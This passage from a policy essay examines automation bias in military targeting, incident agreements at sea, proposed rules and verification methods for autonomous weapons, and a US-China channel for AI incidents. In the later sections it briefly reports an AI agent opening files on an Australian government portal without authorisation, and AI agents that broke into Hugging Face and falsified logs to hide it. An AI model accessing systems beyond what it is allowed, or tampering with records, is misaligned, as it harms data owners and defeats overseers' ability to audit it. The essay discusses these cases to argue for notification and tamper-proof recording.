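An approver also needs to know what the approval is for. Bode lists several suggested purposes, such as catching errors, slowing decisions down, protecting human dignity and making sure somebody is accountable. They require different things. An officer who is there to catch errors needs independent evidence, while one who is there to slow decisions down needs the authority to delay a strike. An officer who is there only to be accountable may be blamed for mistakes she had no realistic chance of preventing.

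### When automation makes fewer mistakes

More human involvement can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Bode and Watts treat this as a case of too little trust in the machine.

In January 2020 an Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. They had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the crew were probably operating the system manually, because the airliner's flight would not have matched the software's criteria for a cruise missile. If so, better use of the software might have saved the passengers. But according to another account they cite, the automatic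 mode targets anything it does not recognise as friendly, which might have been just as deadly.

The argument for automation is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that people who insisted on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, every shot needed the Air Force's permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the permission rule was never tested against an attack.

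The right amount of automation therefore depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. If a dozen missiles are approaching through otherwise empty airspace, the crew should probably let the system fire. They should probably slow it down when there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

This defence of automation does not easily apply to a headquarters that is choosing buildings to bomb. A house will still be there tomorrow, unlike a mobile missile launcher, which may disappear within minutes. An officer with a long list of houses is usually under time pressure because commanders want more strikes, and those commanders can remove the pressure.

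### Turning good practice into a written standard

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. A defence ministry could put the most useful measures into a directive so that they do not depend on each unit's habits.

The directive could set minimum steps for reviewing a recommended target. For example, an analyst would have to consult at least one source that the software had not used, and shortly before the strike a second person would have to check who else was present. The ministry could also limit how many targets one officer may review in a shift. Only targets that had been through every step would go on the list.

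Officers could record their reasons for approving a target in a sentence or two. "Two sources place him at the launch site this morning" would be acceptable, but "the software rated him highly" would not. Writing this down would slow the decision, which is part of the benefit, and would let investigators see later what the officer knew. Officers may paste in the same sentence every time, so someone has to read a sample of the entries.

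Auditors could then examine how often officers accept recommendations. An acceptance rate of 99% is a warning sign if earlier tests showed that 10% of the recommendations were wrong. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that officers are catching the mistakes. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who rejects 10 at random would catch only one mistake on average, but would have the same acceptance rate as a colleague who rejected only the 10 wrong ones.

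A better test would be to add some targets that the auditors know are wrong, with a safeguard so that nobody can attack them. If officers approved most of these, the ministry would know their review was not working, whatever their overall acceptance rate. It could then give them more time or better information before blaming them.

Publishing the review steps would give rivals some idea of how quickly a state can approve strikes, without revealing its targets or its software. Rivals can partly observe air defence practice by watching how a navy's guns react to aircraft over many years. The work of a targeting headquarters is hidden, so a published procedure may be the only evidence they have of it, although it would not prove that anyone follows the procedure.

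Commanders will reasonably want an exception for emergencies. The directive should name the officers who can use it and require them to record why, because an exception that anyone can use without giving a reason could soon become routine.

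## Incident rules, notification and verification

A targeting directive applies to one army's officers, but when rival forces meet at sea, each side also needs to know what the other will do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for such meetings in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a confidence-building measure that limited how crews behaved but not which weapons they carried. Proposed rules for encounters with autonomous craft borrow heavily from the agreement.

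### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, Soviet and American crews often tried to intimidate each other by flying low over ships or bumping them on purpose. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes of an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew, as Pedrozo recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). The United States had proposed talks two months earlier. The Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, but the two sides then finished the text in just two rounds.

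A captain could follow most of the rules without asking anyone. Ships operating near each other had to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and a ship on surveillance could not get in the way of the vessel it was watching. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at those ships' bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also had to give advance notice of any action on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. According to a paper from JIIA, a Tokyo research institute, the agreement also set up flag signals for communication between the navies and relied on commanders' self-control.

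The two navies also met every year to review each other's complaints, and they exchanged messages through naval attachés rather than diplomats. In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship, the Harlan County, and considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon lawyer talked officials out of it by arguing that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that postponing it would let Moscow claim that Washington had broken the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment.

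The reviews changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The Americans had changed how their own fighters approached Soviet bombers.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. The agreement probably deserves only part of the credit, since the two governments signed it at a summit meant to improve relations generally. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's history, Bogart notes that the book lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That averages about seven a year up to 2016, so either incidents kept falling after 1974 or the two sources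 count different things.

The rules also could not settle where each side's ships were allowed to go. In 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about foreign warships' right to pass through. Still, the reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *Annual INCSEA Consultations* (2021) announced a meeting in Moscow for that May, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

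The United States and China have had less success. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. Pedrozo opposed a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. One of his reasons, that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal status, is less convincing now. His better reason was that most of the harassment came from Chinese law enforcement ships and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. The talks have continued. Officers from both countries met in Honolulu in November 2025, according to DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025).

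### A version for autonomous craft

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Its main argument for the agreement is that rivals can see how a drone behaves even though they cannot see its code. It also recommends self-enforcing rules, so that a state that breaks them mostly hurts itself.

The agreement would need to cover every armed or surveillance craft that a state controls, whoever operates it. Otherwise a government could move its uncrewed boats from the navy to the coastguard and escape the rules. The agreement would also have to protect the craft themselves. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days.

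*Marking* would tell a foreign captain what kind of craft he is facing. Horowitz and Scharre suggest paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that signal how much autonomy a craft has. A scale of autonomy would probably confuse people, because many craft can switch modes and even their own operators sometimes misunderstand them. It would be simpler to mark only that nobody is on board and that the weapon can fire without an order. A navy might still lie by marking a remotely operated boat as autonomous to frighten others away, or by leaving an autonomous one unmarked to avoid attention.

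*Safe distances* should depend on how long people need to react. If two boats approach each other at 30 knots each, the gap closes by one nautical mile a minute. Suppose officers need five minutes to identify a craft, contact its owner and get an answer:

5 minutes × 1 nautical mile per minute = 5 nautical miles

Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute, so the same five minutes would require a distance of 75 nautical miles. The Taiwan Strait is narrower than that in places. A distance rule can therefore give people time at sea but seldom in the air. For aircraft, the agreement would have to specify what the machine does by itself, such as turning away when it comes within ten miles of a foreign aircraft.

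*Declared operating areas* would warn others where autonomous craft are and when they will leave. The end time matters because a craft that has lost its radio link may keep fighting after a ceasefire. States could also agree to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre think this would be difficult because the most dangerous areas are usually those that both sides claim, and a government may feel that staying out weakens its claim. They expect the rule to work best where both governments already accept that a dispute exists.

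The agreement would also need *a way to signal that an act was unintended*. If an autonomous boat opens fire, its opponents may not know whether its government ordered the attack, its programmers failed to foresee the situation or its sensors gave a false reading, whereas with a crewed ship they can assume that somebody on board decided to fire.

Finally, each side would have *a duty to explain*, first within hours and then in detail at the annual review. At first, it might say only whether the act was intended and whether similar craft remain at sea. At the review, it should give the cause and describe what its navy has changed, much as the Americans changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

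If states cannot agree on any of this, one could announce its own rule. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a declaration that autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy followed that rule, none would have a reason to fire first. But a sensor that mistook a flare for gunfire could still set off an exchange in which each ship's system recorded the other as having fired first.

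### The same encounter with and without rules

A frigate from one country is patrolling a strait at night when it meets an armed, uncrewed boat from a rival. The frigate launches its helicopter to take a closer look. The boat's software misclassifies the helicopter's low approach as an attack, and the boat fires a burst, which misses.

Without shared rules, the captain cannot tell whether anyone ordered the shots or whether more will follow, and he has nobody to call. He sinks the boat in self-defence. Two more boats, programmed to protect the group, then fire on the frigate and kill four sailors. Six minutes after the helicopter took off, each government has evidence that the other side attacked first.

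With the rules in place, the captain has a notice that armed uncrewed boats will operate in the eastern half of the strait until noon on Friday. He sees the lights that mark a boat able to fire without an order and keeps his helicopter five miles away, so the boat probably never fires.

Suppose the helicopter pilot strays too close and the autonomous boat fires. The rules require any autonomous craft that has fired to stop, point its gun away and hold fire until a person releases it. The captain can see the gun turn away. A minute later the boat's controllers radio that the shots were unintended and that they have locked the weapons on all three boats. The captain recalls the helicopter and reports the incident, and his government demands an explanation the next morning.

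This second version depends on rules that navies would resist. A boat that must stop after firing is defenceless if the attack was real, so commanders would want an exception in wartime. The controllers also have to know that the boat has fired, and they may not know if someone is jamming the link.

A government could also abuse the signal by deliberately harassing its rival and calling each case a malfunction. The annual review offers some protection, because a pattern is harder to excuse than a single event. Suppose a navy has told its rival that its boats malfunction in about 1 encounter in 200. If the malfunctions are independent, the chance of three or more in 50 encounters is only about 0.2%. If the navy reports three, either its boats are unsafe or its explanation is dishonest, and its rival can reasonably ask it to withdraw the boats either way.

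### Hotlines and advance notice

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets leaders ask what is happening, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

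Advance notice avoids that problem because the message arrives before the crisis. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other about long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day ahead. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind have lasted, and they want more states to join them now that no treaty limits American and Russian nuclear weapons.

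The notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Notice of an autonomous patrol would be just as useless if it reached a foreign ministry but not the frigate's captain.

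### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said on 25 September that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words a day later, but with the term AI. The next exchange was due "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to the State Council.

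Neither passage defines an incident or mentions armed forces. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

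The channel probably would not cover the boat in the strait, because the software that aims a patrol boat's gun would hardly count as a "superintelligence model" and the two countries already discuss naval encounters in their maritime talks. Some incidents could fall outside both the channel and the talks, such as a military AI agent entering a port's computer network while planning a supply route.

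VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites several specialists on what would trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

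Triolo also pointed out that neither government can share information it does not have. Both would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

### What late notification costs

A civilian case from 2026 shows why prompt notification matters. In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, which VOA describes as a health data portal. The government was told on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

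The dates do not show how much of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the access. A rule that sets a deadline of 24 hours after discovery would not speed up the discovery of an intrusion that nobody notices until August. A company would also have to monitor its agents well enough to detect the intrusion.

Either way, the Australians went ten weeks without a warning from the company that could have led them to close the gap in the portal and notify the people whose files the agent had opened. Evidence also disappears during such a delay. If a portal keeps its access records for 60 days, all records of a June intrusion are gone by 10 September, and investigators must rely on the company's own account.

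Australia and the United States are close allies, so the ten-week delay was unlikely to start a confrontation, but the same delay could be dangerous between rivals. If Chinese officials found an American AI agent in a hospital network during a dispute over Taiwan, they would have good reason to suspect the start of a cyber campaign and might respond by entering American networks. A message from Washington on the first day might not convince them, but one that arrived after they had traced the agent to an American company would look like an excuse.

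The Australian case would have required a notification under Triolo's threshold but might not have under Chan's, since opening files does not necessarily cause serious harm. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for a new channel, because small incidents would let officials practise and learn how truthful the other side is. But it would also produce many more messages, each of which could expose a weakness in a company's product. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

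### Why limits on autonomy are hard to check

Incident rules cover conduct that others can see, so they are much easier to verify than a treaty limiting autonomy itself would be. Scharre and Lamberth examine the verification problem in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022).

The first difficulty with verification is that the same hardware can select targets with or without human control. A missile that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that does not, and a camera on a drone might serve a remote pilot or a targeting program. The second difficulty is that a single software update can undo whatever an inspector has just confirmed, whereas building forbidden missiles would take much longer and be easier to notice. This second difficulty also applies to nuclear warning software.

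Inspection also reveals the settings that navies keep secret to prevent enemies from building decoys. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Inspectors might therefore disagree even with full access.

Scharre and Lamberth consider monitoring devices that would raise an alert whenever software changed. These would detect changes made between inspections, but the alerts could be misread. If a navy fixed a navigation fault just before a conflict, the alert might convince its rival that the navy was preparing to cheat.

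### Four kinds of evidence

States could still collect partial evidence, and some of it would reveal little about how a weapon works.

In a *test demonstration*, a navy would invite foreign officers to watch its boats meet other vessels. The visitors could check that a boat keeps its distance and stops after firing. They would learn how that boat behaved with that day's software, which the navy might have prepared for the visit. Letting the visitors choose the boats would help. If 10 boats in a fleet of 100 carried forbidden software, and the test always revealed it, the chance of finding at least one by testing five at random would be:

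1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) ≈ 0.42

Testing 20 boats would raise the chance to about 90%. But the result would be out of date after the next update.

*Secured logs* are more useful after an incident. Each boat would record its sensor data, its mode and any human order in a sealed device, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Every hour the navy would send its rival a digital fingerprint of that hour's log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character is altered. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. If the boat fires on a helicopter, the navy can hand over only that hour's log, and the rival can check that it matches the fingerprint received at the time.

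A match would prove that nobody changed the record later, but not that it was accurate when the boat made it. A navy could feed the recorder false data, claim the recorder sank or refuse to open it. The software might also tamper with its own record. VOA cites a Reuters report that AI agents which broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The recorder would therefore have to be designed so that the software it monitors cannot tamper with it.

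*Declared procedures* are the easiest option. A state might declare that only a ship's captain can authorise the autonomous mode, and only within a specified area. Secret orders could contradict the declaration, but rivals could still compare it with the state's conduct. If an autonomous boat fired outside every declared area, they would know that either the declaration was false or someone broke the procedure.

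*Hardware evidence* is the closest to the physical measurements that inspectors used for missiles. An engineer could build a boat whose gun fires only when a radio signal from shore closes a circuit. The boat's computer would have no access to that circuit, and inspectors could examine it without seeing any targeting code. This would show that the boat cannot fire alone, but it would not show that a person sends the signal, because a computer on shore could send it automatically. The navy could also rewire the boat later, but that would take longer than a software update and leave traces.

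| Evidence | What it can prove | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Test demonstration | How the tested craft behaved that day | Load special software for the visit, or change it afterwards |
| Secured log | Nobody altered the record after the event | Record false data, or withhold the recorder |
| Declared procedure | Only what the state has promised | Issue secret orders |
| Hardware | The craft cannot fire without an outside signal | Automate the signal, or rewire the craft |

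Scharre and Lamberth also suggest a ban based on hardware, covering a whole class of weapon that inspectors can recognise from outside. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those with a human pilot. Cold War treaties similarly limited entire classes of missile so that nobody had to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would deprive armies of many weapons to which nobody objects, and after the war in Ukraine few armies would give up small armed drones.

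### Blinding lasers and submarines

Past arms control gives some idea of which limits might last. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control's success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems, and military value usually matters most. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether other states can verify that they do, and how many states have to take part.

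The CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently meets most of these conditions. The rule is easy to understand and is based on the weapon's purpose, so it did not depend on predicting how lasers would develop. Armies also lost very little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth admit it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, but states have kept to the ban.

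The limits on submarine warfare failed although states had strong humanitarian reasons for them. Under the rules that governments reaffirmed in the 1930s, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first getting the ship's passengers and crew to safety. To do that, the submarine had to surface, which exposed it to ramming or shelling by even a lightly armed merchant ship. Captains often could not obey the rule without endangering their own crews. Germany abandoned the limits early in the Second World War, and within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

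A rule that a person must approve every attack could fail for the same reason. A drone can wait for its operator's approval in peacetime, but when an enemy jams the radio link, it has to abandon its attack or attack without approval. An army losing hundreds of drones a day to jamming would be strongly tempted to switch on the autonomous mode. The rule would also allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, and Scharre and Lamberth find that such rules have a worse record in war than complete bans. The landmine treaty looks like a complete ban partly because its drafters put the exceptions into the definitions.

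The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser ban is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. She seems right about autonomous weapons in general, which have many uses and no obvious substitute when communications fail. The precedent is better for a narrow ban with a clear purpose, such as one on weapons designed to hunt people. But such a ban would be harder to verify than the laser ban, because a program that recognises vehicles can be retrained to recognise people.

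Incident rules avoid several of these problems. They apply mainly in peacetime, when navies give up little by obeying them, and two navies can adopt them without waiting for anyone else. Scharre and Lamberth note that the detailed arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had the same two advantages.

### When restraint lasts without inspectors

Many agreements have worked without formal inspection. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for it, perhaps because governments assumed they could see one another building battleships. The American and Soviet treaties of the 1970s relied on each side's own satellites. In both cases a state could discover cheating for itself.

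Restraint can also last when the victim could respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. Syria's government later gassed its own people without fear of such retaliation. Legal force seems to have mattered little. The United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement on neutron bombs but refrained from pursuing them, while several states broke binding treaties in wartime.

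Horowitz and Scharre note that agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their border in 2020, but that both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably kept the number of deaths down. The soldiers did not need inspectors to detect gunfire, because they would have heard the first shot themselves, and each side knew that the other could shoot back.

Autonomy in a weapon seldom meets these conditions. A rival might suspect autonomy if a drone kept attacking after losing its radio link, but could not be sure that the link was dead. The rival could retaliate in kind, but that might only lead both armies to use the forbidden mode.

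Without inspection, a state can try to make its promise more convincing by giving itself more to lose if it breaks it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise helps if the government values its reputation more than what it would gain by cheating, but that gain may grow as its technology improves. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office or when the same leaders discover how much power they have. However, Patell and Guest think a rival that is unsure of American intentions may need only modest reassurance to stay calm.

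Both points apply to the uncrewed boats. A navy gains little by sending one too close to a foreign frigate in peacetime, so the embarrassment of a complaint at the next annual review may be enough to deter it. In a war for control of the strait, an autonomous mode that keeps working under jamming could decide who wins, and a navy is unlikely to leave it switched off to protect its reputation.
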